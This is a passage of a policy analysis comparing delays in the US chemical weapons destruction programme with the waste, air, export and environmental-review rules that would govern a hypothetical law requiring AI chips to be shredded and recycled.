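In 2003 GAO estimated that delays since 2001 had added $256 million to costs at five sites. It attributed $116 million to funding, $75 million to the Tooele accident and $65 million to environmental permitting, and did not list lawsuits as a cause.

GAO's permitting category combines contractor mistakes, the Army's own changes and a real pollution problem, some of which would have caused delays under any rules. Anniston accounted for $45 million of the permitting share. Alabama rejected a furnace test there because a subcontractor had not followed the procedure in the permit. Umatilla accounted for the other $20 million. The Army had reprogrammed software and changed the design there, which required permit modifications, and in October 2002 state regulators stopped the surrogate burns because the furnaces were emitting unexpectedly large amounts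 of heavy metals. None of these examples involves a state office delaying a decision on an application.

GAO also counted some effects of permits as operating problems. It put low destruction rates in that category, but regulators had set some of those rates, as Utah did when it limited Tooele's capacity after each change of agent. GAO did not say how much of the slowness came from such limits.

The label "Funding" is also misleading. The Defense Department had spent $40.5 million on extra protective equipment for communities around Anniston without budgeting for it, and covered most of the expense with money from Pine Bluff and Johnston Atoll. Officials expected the $14.9 million cut at Pine Bluff to cost $90 million, because it contributed to a one-year delay in construction and testing. If the $116 million is counted as a cost of emergency preparation, that cause accounts for 45 percent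 of the total and permitting for 25 percent.

### Anniston from planned start to actual start

The Army's April 1990 schedule called for the Anniston incinerator to start in June 1995. The incinerator burned its first weapon in August 2003, 98 months late. Each row below covers the time from one planned start date to the next, and the last row runs from the final planned date to the actual start.

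| Period | Months | Causes on record |
|---|---|---|
| June 1995 to mid-1996 | About 12 | Late tests on Johnston Atoll; longer estimates for permits and systemisation |
| Mid-1996 to January 2002 | About 67 | More delay on Johnston Atoll; frozen construction money; a contract awarded in 1996; a permit about 8 months late |
| January to July 2002 | 6 | More cautious planning in the 2001 schedule |
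| July 2002 to January 2003 | 6 | The rejected furnace test |
| January to August 2003 | 7 | Emergency preparation, plus 3 days for a lawsuit |

The second row matters most and is the hardest to divide among causes. In 1991 the Army planned to start building at Anniston in 1992. Congress then froze the money until the Johnston Atoll tests succeeded, which took until August 1993. The Army did not meet Congress's conditions for awarding the construction contract until 1995, and awarded it in 1996. Construction still had to wait for Alabama's permit. The Army expected the permit by the end of September 1996, but Hinton reported in March 1997 that state officials expected to issue it that June or July.

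Construction therefore began about five years late. The permit clearly caused the last eight months or so of that delay and may have caused more, because Alabama had not issued a permit by 1993. But the Army also had no contractor and, for part of that time, no money, so an earlier permit would not have helped much.

The delay from the furnace test roughly matches the six-month gap in 2002. Army officials estimated that delay cost $250,000 to $300,000 a day, so $45 million would cover about five or six months of it.

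The plant was ready in January 2003, but members of Congress worried that the surrounding communities were not. The Army agreed to pressurise schools and community buildings within twelve miles to keep agent out, and to arrange protection for people who could not follow emergency instructions. It also took over the sirens nearest the depot and adopted the EPA's new exposure limits. The Army could have dealt with most of this earlier. In July 1996, GAO had reported that Alabama communities near the depot lacked critical emergency items eight years after the preparedness programme began.

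On this count, permit problems explain about 14 of Anniston's 98 months, and six of those followed a subcontractor's mistake. Emergency preparation explains seven.

### Pueblo and Blue Grass

Blue Grass finished last, so its timeline determined how long the whole programme took. About two years passed between the original deadline and the 1996 law that halted plans for an incinerator there. The Defense Department then took more than six years to choose neutralisation, in February 2003. Designing, building and testing the plant took about sixteen years, and destroying the weapons took four.

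The sixteen years are the largest and least explained part of the delay. GAO mostly left Pueblo and Blue Grass out of its 2007 review because their plants were still in design and construction. In 2003 the Defense Department expected Blue Grass to finish by May 2014, so about nine years of the delay arose after the department had settled the dispute over technology.

Neutralisation does not always take so long. Aberdeen started about four years after Maryland issued its permit, and Newport about five and a half years after Indiana did. But those two sites had only bulk containers, while Pueblo and Blue Grass held assembled weapons. The Defense Department also delayed Pueblo by suspending its own work there in 2004 and 2005.

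Comparing Pueblo and Blue Grass with the sites that used incinerators gives a rough measure of the effect of abandoning incineration. In 2007 the Army forecast that its four remaining incinerators would finish between June 2013 and May 2015. If Pueblo and Blue Grass had kept to the same timetable, the programme would have ended about eight years earlier than it did, and earlier still if the incinerators beat those forecasts. It would still have missed the 1994 deadline by up to two decades.

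### The threat of lawsuits and permit refusals

The lawsuits directly caused little delay. The 2002 accident stopped work at Tooele for more than four times as long as the plant had waited for a judge in 1996. But counting lost days leaves out anything the Army or Congress did differently because they expected opposition.

The clearest case is the search for alternatives to incineration. According to GAO, in November 1991 the Army asked the National Research Council to study other methods because the public was worried about incineration. In 1994 the Army began developing neutralisation for Aberdeen and Newport. In 1996 Congress provided $40 million to test alternatives for assembled weapons, under a manager who had never been in charge of incineration. It also barred spending on incinerators at Pueblo and Blue Grass until 180 days after the Defense Department had reported on the alternatives.

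The new office considered six of twelve proposals worth demonstrating but could afford to test only three. Congress later directed another $40 million to the other three. The Army said that to meet the 2007 treaty deadline, it needed permission by 30 June 1999 to go ahead with incineration at the two sites, but that date passed without a decision. State officials told GAO that the Army would have great difficulty getting a permit for any kind of incineration in Colorado or Kentucky.

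There is good evidence that the prospect of permit refusal changed the programme. GAO gives the states' unwillingness to accept incineration as one of two reasons the Army chose Pueblo and Blue Grass to test alternatives; the other was the ban on spending. The evidence that lawsuits changed the programme is much weaker. Kentucky passed its strict permit law by 1992, four years before opponents first sued over Tooele in federal court, and GAO mentions no lawsuit in its account of the 1996 legislation. The same groups lobbied, attended permit hearings and went to court, so litigation may have added to the pressure on Congress, but GAO's reports don't show how much.

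Opposition to incineration delayed the end of the programme by years, but Pueblo and Blue Grass held only about 10 percent of the stockpile. Hinton warned that other states might hold back permits until the report on alternatives was ready. However, Oregon had granted its permit a month before he testified, and by 2000 the Army was building incinerators in Alabama, Arkansas and Oregon.

### Safety and acceptance at the neutralisation sites

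Opponents could reply that the delay had some benefit, and Aberdeen's record partly supports them. Aberdeen finished destroying 1,622 tons of mustard agent by February 2006, two years earlier than the 2001 schedule called for, and as of September 2007 it was the only mainland site to have finished. Newport was 46 percent done by then, and the Army put its chance of finishing by April 2012 at 98 percent, compared with between 1 and 19 percent for the four incinerators.

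These results are weak evidence of which method was better. The Army had picked Aberdeen and Newport for neutralisation partly because their stockpiles were relatively simple. Up to September 2007, Tooele destroyed an average of about 70 tons a month by incineration and Anniston about 15. Newport averaged about 20 tons a month by neutralisation, and Aberdeen at least 48 until it finished. The type of munition probably affected the rate more than the method did.

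Aberdeen also started slowly. In the first two months it processed only 57 of its 1,815 containers, handling at most two a day instead of the planned twelve, and it had to treat those 57 again because more agent had hardened inside than expected. It still beat the 2001 schedule, largely because the Army simplified the process after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and sent the waste liquid elsewhere.

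Neither method has a clearly better overall safety record. By 2007 the programme had not caused a death or an environmental catastrophe through a chemical accident at any site. There is better evidence for particular improvements. Regulators found the heavy metals at Umatilla before the plant burned live agent, Anniston's schools got protection they had lacked, and the litigation in Oregon led to whistleblower rules. Some of these gains needed little or no delay, and the Army could have made others while it was still building the plants.

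Neutralisation seems to have made permits easier to get at Aberdeen and Newport. Maryland and Indiana both issued them in 1999, although opposition at these sites had been among the strongest in the country a few years earlier. Hinton reported the National Research Council's view that the Army had successfully involved the state and the public in the work on alternatives for the two sites, but the Council gave this opinion in 1996, before either had a plant. Part of the local acceptance came from treating the waste elsewhere, and people in Ohio, New Jersey and Texas later objected to receiving waste from Newport.

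### What a proper comparison would need

A better estimate would start with a weekly record of what was holding up work at each site, so that overlapping delays were not counted twice. Researchers would have to compare plants with similar munitions and agents, and separate faults that caused delay only because of a permit from faults the Army would have had to fix anyway. They would also need the Army's internal papers to learn which plans it dropped because it expected a lawsuit or the refusal of a permit. Finally, they would have to weigh any benefit from delay against the added risk of storing the weapons for longer.

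Russia's programme was also delayed, and American state regulators and courts had nothing to do with it. Russia had declared more than 40,000 tons of chemical weapons and did not begin destroying them until December 2002, according to GAO. It missed the treaty's interim deadlines for destroying 1 percent and 20 percent, both of which the United States met. But Russia's finances and facilities were too different for the comparison to show how fast the US programme would have gone without state regulators and courts.

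## Waste, air and export rules that would apply to destroyed AI chips

AI chips are made of silicon, copper, plastic and solder, and electronics recyclers routinely shred similar objects. If a law required owners to destroy their chips, current federal waste law would let them avoid most of the permits the Army needed to destroy chemical weapons, as long as they sent the remains to a recycler. Owners who buried or burned the remains could need those permits.

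### Taking the machines apart

Many of the newest AI chips, also called accelerators, sit in racks the size of a wardrobe. One rack of NVIDIA's DGX GB200 system holds 72 accelerators in 18 compute trays, according to *Hardware*, the company's guide to the system. The rack also holds nine trays of switches that link the chips, shelves of power supplies, a backplane of copper cable, and manifolds that carry liquid coolant.

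Workers would first cut the power and deal with the coolant. Liquid carries away about 90 percent of the heat in the newer GB300 rack, according to the product guide from Lenovo, which sells a version of it. Lenovo also advertises connectors that let technicians pull out a tray without draining the system. These would speed up removal, but workers would still have to empty the pipes and the metal plates that sit on the chips. The coolant is usually water mixed with propylene glycol, a fairly harmless antifreeze, and small amounts of corrosion inhibitor and biocide. A data centre needs the local sewage works to agree before it can pour this mixture down the drain. Some systems instead immerse the electronics in fluorinated fluids, which persist in the environment for a very long time and need specialist disposal.

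Batteries have to be removed before shredding, because crushing a lithium battery can short-circuit it and start a fire that is hard to put out. Circuit boards often carry a small lithium cell that keeps a clock running, and the building has cabinets of lithium-ion or lead-acid batteries for backup power.

The shredder then tears up the boards. An accelerator's fast memory sits in the same package as its processor, so shredding the package destroys both. Network switches, power supplies and storage drives could still be used in other computers unless the statute also covered them. Dust from the shredding can contain lead from solder, beryllium from connector springs, glass fibre and flame retardants. Federal workplace rules limit lead in the air to 50 micrograms per cubic metre over an eight-hour shift, and beryllium to 0.2. These limits apply however the waste rules classify the boards.

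No US law defines how small the pieces must be for an AI chip to count as destroyed. The National Security Agency wants classified solid-state memory reduced to 2-millimetre particles. The silicon in a large AI chip is about 3 centimetres across, so shredding it into pieces much larger than 2 millimetres would still ruin it. Finer shredding would reassure foreign inspectors but also put more dust into the air.

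After shredding, the pieces go to a smelter or a landfill. In a smelter, the plastic burns and the gold, silver and palladium dissolve in molten copper. Refiners later separate these metals from the copper. The furnace gases can carry lead fumes and dioxins, so the smelter has to clean them. In a landfill, the main concern is lead seeping into groundwater. Smelting destroys a chip far more completely than burial because no circuitry survives in molten copper.

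### When a working chip becomes waste

The federal hazardous-waste rules, in part 261 of Title 40 of the Code of Federal Regulations, apply only to discarded material. In the online text (eCFR) current to 6 August 2026, material is discarded if its owner disposes of it, burns it, or stores or treats it as a step towards doing either. Some kinds of recycling also count as discarding. A chip that is in use, or stored for later installation, is not waste.

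Regulators would find it hard to decide when a working chip that nobody may legally run becomes waste. Colorado and the Army disagreed on the same question about usable shells at Pueblo, and the appeals court decided the case without answering it. For chips, a regulator could pick the day the statute took effect, the day the owner switched the machine off, or the day the owner sent the chip for shredding. The date matters because a company that produces large amounts of hazardous waste can normally store it for only 90 days without a permit. Under MIRI's draft treaty, a retired chip would still count as a working one until an international body certified its destruction, but a state waste inspector could consider the same chip discarded months earlier. Congress could easily prevent this dispute by specifying in the statute when a chip becomes waste.

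### The recycling exclusions

Federal rules are lenient for chips sent to a recycler. One question in EPA's *HSM Checklist* (2023), a questionnaire for classifying materials that might be hazardous when recycled, is whether the material is scrap metal. Part 261 defines scrap metal as metal parts, including pieces joined by solder, that can be recycled when "worn or superfluous". The word "superfluous" fairly literally describes a working chip that nobody is allowed to run.

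J. J. Keller's *CRTs and circuit boards*, a guide from a commercial compliance publisher, classifies whole used circuit boards as scrap metal, which is exempt from the hazardous-waste rules when recycled. It classifies whole unused boards as unused commercial products, which the rules do not regulate at all. Chips still in warehouses would probably count as unused. In practice, neither category falls under the hazardous-waste rules as long as the metal goes to a recycler.

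Shredding a circuit board changes its legal category. Part 261 does not treat shredded boards as "processed scrap metal" and gives them a separate exclusion in section 261.4(a)(14). Under that exclusion, shredded boards on their way to recycling are not solid waste if the owner stores them in containers that prevent releases to the environment and they are free of mercury switches, mercury relays, nickel-cadmium batteries and lithium batteries. The container rule is there to stop fine metal particles from escaping, according to *EPA excludes shredded PWBs from RCRA definition of solid waste* (Lynch, 1997), a message sent to an industry mailing list when the EPA adopted the exclusion.

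A hurried operation could fail the battery condition. If workers shredded whole trays with the lithium clock cells still in place, the mixture would fall outside the exclusion. Lighter federal rules for recovering precious metals might still apply, since the boards contain gold, but the operator would then need shipping papers and records that the exclusion doesn't require. Removing a coin cell takes seconds, but an operator with hundreds of thousands of trays would have to plan for the work.

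When a recycler shreds, crushes or sorts steel cabinets and copper plates, they count as processed scrap metal, which part 261 also excludes.

In an enforcement case, an owner who claims one of these exclusions must prove that it applies, using documents such as contracts to show that a market exists for the material. A recycler must have the equipment to do the work. Recycling that is only a pretext counts as disposal. Part 261 does not require metal recovery to be the owner's main motive, so a programme whose purpose is to get rid of chips should still qualify if a smelter recovers the copper and gold.

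An owner who delays recycling could also lose the exemption. Part 261 treats scrap as waste if the owner accumulates it "speculatively". To avoid that, the owner must have a feasible way to recycle the scrap, and each calendar year must recycle, or send elsewhere for recycling, at least 75 percent of the amount held at the start of the year. An owner with 10,000 tonnes of whole boards on 1 January would have to recycle or send off at least 7,500 tonnes by the end of December. The exclusion for shredded boards does not repeat this rule, but it applies to boards "being recycled", which would hardly describe drums of shreds kept for years as evidence for treaty inspectors. Inspectors who wanted physical proof could keep samples and let the rest go to the smelter.

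### Burial and the lead test

Both circuit-board exclusions apply only if the boards are recycled. Boards or shreds that the owner sends to a landfill are hazardous waste if they are ignitable, corrosive, reactive or toxic. EPA's *New International Requirements for Electrical and Electronic Waste* confirms that US law treats electronic waste sent for disposal this way, and that whoever produces the waste is responsible for classifying it.

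For circuit boards the likely problem is toxicity from lead. A laboratory reduces the sample to pieces smaller than 9.5 millimetres, tumbles it for about 18 hours in a weak acid that imitates landfill liquid, and measures what dissolves. The waste is hazardous if the liquid contains 5 milligrams of lead per litre or more. Since the test uses twenty parts of liquid to one part of solid by weight, there is a ceiling on the result:

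highest possible lead in the liquid (mg per litre) = total lead in the waste (mg per kg) ÷ 20

A board with less than 100 milligrams of lead per kilogram therefore cannot fail the test. Older boards with tin-lead solder contained far more and often failed. Newer machines use mostly lead-free solder, and Lenovo describes its GB300 hardware as complying with RoHS, the European rules on hazardous substances in electronics. RoHS generally allows up to 1,000 milligrams of lead per kilogram in each separate material, and exempts some solders that are mostly lead. If a whole board averaged 1,000 milligrams per kilogram and all the lead dissolved, the liquid would reach 50 milligrams per litre, ten times the limit. In practice most of the lead stays in the board, and the average is probably much lower. But a board that complies with RoHS could still fail, so somebody would have to run the test.

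There would at least be few models to test, because the five chip designers tracked in *AI Chip Sales*, by the research group Epoch AI, account for the large majority of the world's AI computing capacity. A federal agency could test each common board once and publish the results, so that each data centre wouldn't have to commission its own tests and argue with its state about them.

Boards that pass the test can go to an ordinary landfill if the state allows it, but boards that fail are subject to the full hazardous-waste system. One GB200 rack weighs more than a tonne, so a data centre that discarded a single failing rack in a month would legally be a large generator and could store the waste for only 90 days. A treatment company would usually have to bind the lead with something like cement until a repeat of the test gave less than 0.75 milligrams per litre, and then bury the result. Under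 Part 261, treated waste that no longer shows the hazardous characteristic stops being hazardous waste, but it still has to meet the standards for land disposal.

Burial could only be justified on security grounds. MIRI's draft forbids salvaging parts from destroyed chips without permission, and a cautious negotiator might extend that ban to recovering any materials. That would be a mistake, because copper from a smelter is no more useful for building AI than copper from a mine, and banning its recovery would forfeit the exemption that makes permits unnecessary.

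### Batteries

Different rules apply to batteries, because most waste lithium-ion batteries are probably hazardous under RCRA. The EPA considers them likely to be ignitable and reactive, and recommends handling them as "universal waste", a category with simpler rules for common hazardous items such as batteries, lamps and aerosol cans. A handler needs no permit, can generally keep the batteries for up to a year, and has to notify the authorities if more than 5,000 kilograms are on site. The backup batteries in a large data centre could easily weigh more than that. The plant that recycles the batteries may need a permit to store them.

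Owners can manage lead-acid batteries under the universal-waste rules or under separate rules for batteries whose lead a smelter will recover. But they may not need to discard the backup batteries. These aren't specific to AI, so if another tenant can use the building and its power supply, the batteries can stay in service instead of becoming waste.

### Which routes need a permit

The table applies the federal rules to the main ways of getting rid of an AI server. States can be stricter.

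| What happens to the hardware | Status under federal rules | Hazardous-waste permit |
|---|---|---|
| Whole boards go to a metal recycler | Scrap metal, exempt | None |
| Shredded boards, without batteries and in containers, go to a smelter | Not solid waste | None |
| Steel and copper parts go to a metal recycler | Excluded scrap metal | None |
| Intact lithium-ion batteries go to a battery recycler | Universal waste | None for the data centre; the recycler may need one for storage |
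| Boards that pass the lead test go to a landfill | Ordinary solid waste | None, though the landfill needs its state permit |
| Boards that fail the lead test go to a landfill | Hazardous waste | Yes, for the treatment and disposal plants |
| Boards that fail the lead test go to an incinerator | Hazardous waste | Yes, with a trial burn |

A "yes" in the last column does not mean that anyone has to apply for a new permit, because a data centre can send its waste to a commercial landfill or treatment plant that already has one. The Army could not do this, because the destruction mandate required plants designed solely for chemical weapons. Copying that requirement into a chip law, perhaps to make inspection easier, would risk bringing back the permit delays. Putting inspectors inside existing recycling plants could provide much the same security.

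A chip-shredding plant that needs no hazardous-waste permit would lack a legal defence that a permit can provide. At Tooele, the appeals court threw out the opponents' claim of imminent danger because it was really an attack on a state permit. Under Part 261, the exclusions do not limit the EPA's power to act against an imminent hazard, for which a broader definition of waste applies, and citizens can bring similar claims under RCRA. Neighbours of a chip shredder could therefore take such a claim straight to a federal court. They would still have to show a real danger, which would be difficult if the plant kept its dust in containers and behind filters.

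Krueger's plan to eliminate chip factories would leave behind process chemicals, many of which would be hazardous waste by any test. The federal rules do not cover waste inside manufacturing equipment while the equipment is in use, but they apply if the waste is still there 90 days after production stops. A law that shut a factory overnight would start that 90-day period immediately. Few US factories would be affected, since nearly all leading AI chips come from TSMC, whose plants are mostly in Taiwan, though it is investing heavily in Arizona.

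### What a million accelerators weigh

A GB200 rack with 72 accelerators weighs 1.36 tonnes, according to TechRadar's *This is what Nvidia's exaflop supercomputer in a rack looks like*. A million accelerators would fill about 13,900 racks:

1,000,000 ÷ 72 × 1.36 tonnes ≈ 18,900 tonnes

The estimate is similar for a different machine. The main version of the DGX B300 server, which has eight accelerators, weighs 168 kilograms according to NVIDIA. Servers holding a million chips would therefore weigh 21,000 tonnes, not counting racks and network equipment. Both totals are less than the 31,500 tons of chemical agent that the Army had to destroy.

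Much of that weight is cabinet, cable and power supply. Lenovo lists a compute tray at 29 kilograms and a switch tray at 17. The 18 compute trays and nine switch trays in a rack weigh 675 kilograms, roughly half the rack's weight, and the trays for a million accelerators would weigh about 9,400 tonnes. If the statute covered only the trays, owners could leave the racks in place.

A million accelerators with their racks, at 18,900 tonnes, would add less than 0.3 percent to the electronic waste the United States produces each year. The United Nations puts that waste at roughly 7 million tonnes, including refrigerators and washing machines. The EPA's narrower figure for consumer electronics was 2.7 million US tons in 2018. Recyclers took 38.5 percent of that, or about 940,000 tonnes, and the accelerators and racks would equal 2 percent of the amount recyclers took.

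Smelters that can handle circuit boards are scarcer than shredders. The German company Aurubis opened one in Georgia in 2025, designed to process about 180,000 tonnes of complex metal scrap a year. The racks and trays from a million accelerators would take up about a tenth of its annual capacity. However, the plant has other customers and cannot run on circuit boards alone.

A million chips is now a small share of the total. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* estimates that the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million worldwide by the end of 2025. That count includes retired chips and some that may not have been installed yet. Production has since accelerated. Josh You, in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, puts shipments of Google's TPU chips alone at about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026. If all 20 million chips came with as much hardware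 as those in a GB200 rack, the total would weigh around 380,000 tonnes, which the Georgia smelter would take about two years to process. Only part of that hardware is in the United States, and other countries have smelters too.

Labour might be a tighter limit than smelting. The racks for a million accelerators contain about 375,000 trays. If one person needed half an hour to remove a tray, take off its cooling plates and pull its batteries, 500 people working eight-hour days would need about 47 days. A shredder that handled 5 tonnes an hour would need to run continuously for 78 days to destroy the trays, so two or three machines would keep pace with the workers. The half hour and the 5 tonnes are assumptions, and inspection could easily take longer than the dismantling or the shredding. Even then, the work would take months, whereas the Army spent years on each site.

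### Air permits for shredders and smelters

The waste exclusions do not affect Clean Air Act requirements. A shredder gives off dust, and most states require a permit before anyone builds a new source of air pollution, though many exempt small sources or offer a standard permit with fixed conditions.

A chip shredder would probably emit well below the threshold at which federal law treats a plant as a major source of air pollution. That threshold is generally 100 US tons a year of a common pollutant such as dust, or 10 tons of a single hazardous pollutant such as lead compounds. Suppose, pessimistically, that one plant shredded all 9,400 tonnes of trays within a year and that 0.5 percent became airborne dust. That would be about 47 tonnes of dust, and filters that caught 99 percent of it would let out less than half a tonne, very little of it lead.

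Recyclers already hold whatever air permits they need, but a permit can limit a plant's operating hours or how much it processes. A plant that took on a sudden batch of AI servers could reach its limit and have to ask the state to change its permit. The chemical weapons plants repeatedly had this trouble with their hazardous-waste permits. Lawmakers could reduce the risk by spreading the work over many recyclers, or by checking recyclers' permit limits before setting a deadline. Some companies drive mobile shredders to their customers to destroy hard drives. Using these shredders on AI chips would avoid transporting the chips intact, but they might need approval in each state where they worked.

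Smelters are much harder to permit. A new one large enough to count as a major source needs approval before construction begins, and the state has up to a year to decide after it receives a complete application. The plant must also not raise lead in the surrounding air above the national limit of 0.15 micrograms per cubic metre, averaged over three months. Construction takes years more, so a programme with a deadline would have to use existing smelters.

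Burning boards just to dispose of them would be the worst choice. Even if the boards passed the lead test, the furnace would probably have to meet federal standards for solid-waste incinerators. If the boards failed, the furnace would need a hazardous-waste permit, and people living nearby could make the same arguments about dioxins that opponents used against the Army for two decades.

### State waste and electronics laws

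States that run RCRA in the EPA's place do not have to adopt every federal exclusion, so the rules for a particular data centre depend on which state it is in. The Indiana Administrative Code, for instance, has its own exclusions. It excludes shredded circuit boards under conditions on storage similar to the federal ones, and its exclusion for other scrap metal looks broader than the federal one.

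California is stricter. It treats many discarded electronic devices as universal waste, so handlers have to notify the state and meet its standards for dismantling and shredding. It also has a limit of 1,000 milligrams of lead per kilogram of waste, which counts all the lead and not only the part that dissolves, so a circuit board could pass the federal leaching test and still be hazardous waste in California. A company that shredded servers in several states would have to work out which rules apply in each, which is manageable but slow if the company starts after the destruction order arrives.

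About half the states also have electronics recycling laws, but these would have limited relevance to AI chips because most make manufacturers pay to collect televisions, monitors and computers from households. Washington State's programme also serves small businesses, charities and schools. New York's law covers small-scale servers, but that term refers to machines built much like desktop computers and would hardly describe a 1.36-tonne rack.

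These programmes are also a poor fit for the chips' owners. Most of the world's AI computing power belongs to a few large companies, chiefly Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. They would hire commercial recyclers, and either they or the government would pay. Some state laws, however, forbid anyone, including businesses, to put certain electronics in a landfill. If such a ban covered servers, their boards could not be buried even if they passed the lead test.

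Ownership of AI chips is concentrated, so a handful of companies could arrange most of the work, which should make the paperwork easier. But developers and outside investors own some AI data centres jointly with the companies that use them, so a statute would have to specify which owner must classify the waste and sign for it.

### Sending the remains abroad

American recyclers have long exported circuit boards because most of the smelters that specialise in them are abroad. Exporting the boards became harder on 1 January 2025, when amendments to the Basel Convention, the main treaty on international shipments of hazardous waste, took effect. The convention has 191 parties (OECD, 2024), but the United States is not one of them.

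Before 2025 the Basel Convention controlled only hazardous electronic waste, and companies could generally trade the rest freely. The convention's *E-waste Amendments* page confirms that the rules changed in 2025. An exporter now needs written consent from the importing country, and from any country the waste passes through, for both hazardous electronic waste (code A1181) and other electronic waste (code Y49). Shredding does not avoid the rule, because Y49 also covers "fractions from shredding", according to the convention secretariat's summary. Metals that a recycler has already separated can escape the new controls, since an older entry in the treaty covers clean metal scrap. A recycler could therefore export sorted copper plates and steel frames much more easily than mixed shreds of circuit board.

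For the United States, which is outside the treaty, the greater difficulty is that parties may not trade controlled waste with non-parties unless they have a separate agreement that meets the treaty's standards. EPA's *International Agreements on Transboundary Shipments of Hazardous Waste* lists the US agreements, which are an OECD arrangement and bilateral agreements with Canada, Mexico, Costa Rica, Malaysia and the Philippines. The last three cover only shipments into the United States. The OECD arrangement is the most useful because it includes several countries with large smelters, but it covers only waste sent for recovery, so it could not be used to send chips overseas for burial.

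The rules vary even within the OECD. Its member countries failed to agree on adopting the Basel changes into the OECD's own system, according to an EU regulation reproduced by Eurlexa. The EU therefore stopped applying its older, less strict entries for non-hazardous electronic waste to trade with countries outside the Union from the start of 2025. The EPA expects most OECD countries to require consent and warns that some may refuse certain American shipments. The Recycled Materials Association's *Basel Convention E-Amendments Set to Enter into Force on January 1, 2025*, written for the recycling companies it represents, predicted that the changes would "significantly restrict" export markets and cause disruption lasting weeks or months. The association has reason to stress the damage, but the EPA's account also suggests that exporting will become harder.

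US law doesn't regulate circuit boards sent for recycling as hazardous waste, so the EPA does not control their export and will not forward a request for consent to the foreign government. The exporter and the foreign smelter have to arrange consent themselves. Lithium-ion batteries are the exception, because exports of universal waste need consent through the EPA's system. A destruction programme that relied on foreign smelters would depend on many private applications to governments with no particular duty to process them quickly.

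Exporting whole machines would raise a further problem, because countries disagree about when used equipment becomes waste. The Basel Convention secretariat's answers to common questions leave the matter to national law, so one country might treat a working AI server as an ordinary product while its neighbour treated it as waste. Shipping working chips to a smelter would be unwise in any case, because a container of them labelled as scrap would attract thieves. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought computing power equal to between 290,000 and 1.6 million of Nvidia's H100 chips into China, despite US export controls.

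It is safer to shred the chips in the United States under inspection and export only the pieces, if at all. For a batch of a million accelerators, the Georgia smelter and the Horne smelter in Quebec, which already takes American circuit boards, might well have enough capacity. Shipments to Quebec would still need whatever consent Canada requires. To process most of the world's 20 million chips, North American smelters would need several years or help from Europe and Asia. Shredding would already have made the chips unusable, so inspectors could certify their destruction without waiting for the smelters, provided the statute counted a chip as destroyed once it was shredded.

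## Environmental review of a chip destruction order

NEPA binds only federal agencies, unlike waste and air rules, which apply to whoever shreds the chips. NEPA would therefore probably not apply to a chip destruction statute that only ordered companies to send their chips to recyclers by a fixed date. It would apply, much as it did to the Army, if the statute told an agency to design and build destruction plants. Even then, a permitting law signed on 3 December 2026 makes it very hard to stop the work with a NEPA lawsuit. No chip destruction statute exists, so this analysis applies current law to a proposal.

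### When an order to private owners is a federal action

Congress is not an agency, so it can pass a law without an environmental impact statement. Negotiating a treaty probably doesn't require one either. In 1993 a federal appeals court rejected a demand for an impact statement on the North American Free Trade Agreement because the President, not an agency, would submit the agreement to Congress.

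NEPA covers "major federal actions", and in 2023 Congress narrowed that term to actions under substantial federal control and responsibility. It excluded enforcement proceedings, as well as private activities that involve little federal money or supervision and whose outcome a federal agency cannot control. A company that shredded its own chips to comply with a statute would therefore not be taking a major federal action, and neither would an agency that sued a company for refusing.

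*Analysis of Key NEPA Rollbacks in the Fiscal Responsibility Act*, which criticised the 2023 changes, warned that the new definition could unsettle decades of case law on which projects need review. According to *The Permitting Bill (BAAJA)*, a page by More Than Just Parks, a public-lands group that opposed the bill, the 2026 law leaves the decision to the agency carrying out the action and lists 15 kinds of action that never count. The page's examples are gas pipeline work and geothermal tests, so a chip programme would have to rely on the general definition.

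An official would still have to confirm that the chips were destroyed. If the official only watches the shredding and signs a certificate, the federal role is small. If owners must first get the official's approval for the site and method, the agency controls how the work is done, and a court could reasonably call that a federal action.

### Discretion over whether and how to destroy

A major federal action does not always require an environmental study. The Congressional Research Service's *H.R. 4776, Standardizing Permitting and Expediting Economic Development Act (SPEED Act)* (2026) lists four exceptions: the action is not final, it belongs to a category the agency has already excluded, a study would conflict with another law, or the agency has no discretion.

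The last exception applies only if the agency has no choice about the action and no authority to consider environmental factors when deciding whether to take it. It comes partly from a 2004 Supreme Court case about Mexican trucks. The agency in that case had to register any trucking company that met the safety rules, so it did not have to study the exhaust from trucks it had no power to keep out.

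The Army could not choose to keep the weapons, because Congress had ordered it to destroy them, but it could choose the method and, at first, the place. Its programme-wide study compared five options, including continued storage, regional centres and a single national site in Utah. An agency carrying out a chip law would be in much the same position if Congress set the date and left the other decisions to the agency.

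Drafters could make NEPA apply by accident. The chemical weapons destruction mandate required "maximum protection for the environment", and similar wording in a chip statute would give the agency authority to weigh environmental factors, which would make the exception harder to claim. Courts held that residents could not enforce that phrase against the Army, so copying it might give neighbours little direct protection while making the agency more likely to have to write an environmental study.

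A short deadline could also rule out an environmental study. In 1976 the Supreme Court considered a law under which a land developer's disclosure statement took effect automatically 30 days after filing. No agency could write an impact statement in 30 days, so the Court held that NEPA had to give way. A chip law with a 120-day limit, like the one for moving chips in MIRI's draft treaty, would conflict with a full impact statement for the same reason, but perhaps not with a shorter study. The Army could not have made this argument in 1985, because Congress had given it almost nine years to destroy the weapons.

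| What the statute orders | What the agency decides | Likely study under NEPA |
|---|---|---|
| Owners shred their chips at any lawful recycler by a set date | Nothing beyond enforcement | None |
| Owners shred their chips at sites and by methods an agency approves | Sites, methods, size of the pieces | A short assessment, or none if an exclusion applies |
| An agency buys the chips and hires recyclers | Contractors, sites, methods | A short assessment |
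| An agency builds shredding plants | Location, design, dust controls | An assessment, possibly a full statement |
| An agency builds a smelter or incinerator | Almost everything | A full impact statement |

### How large a study would be

An agency that is unsure whether an action has significant effects writes an environmental assessment, a shorter document that ends in either a finding of no significant impact or a decision to write the full statement. Waters (2026) notes in *How Federal Courts Set the Scope of NEPA review* that NEPA affects more than 100,000 federal actions a year, and that only a small share need the full statement. The 2023 amendments limit an assessment to one year and 75 pages, and a full statement to two years and 150 pages, or 300 pages if the action is unusually complex. The page limits exclude appendices.

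An environmental assessment would probably be enough for shredding. With good filters, a plant that shredded the trays from a million accelerators would release less than half a tonne of dust. Switching the machines off would benefit the environment much more than shredding them would harm it. At about 120 kilowatts a rack, a million accelerators draw roughly 1.7 gigawatts, somewhat more than a large nuclear reactor produces.

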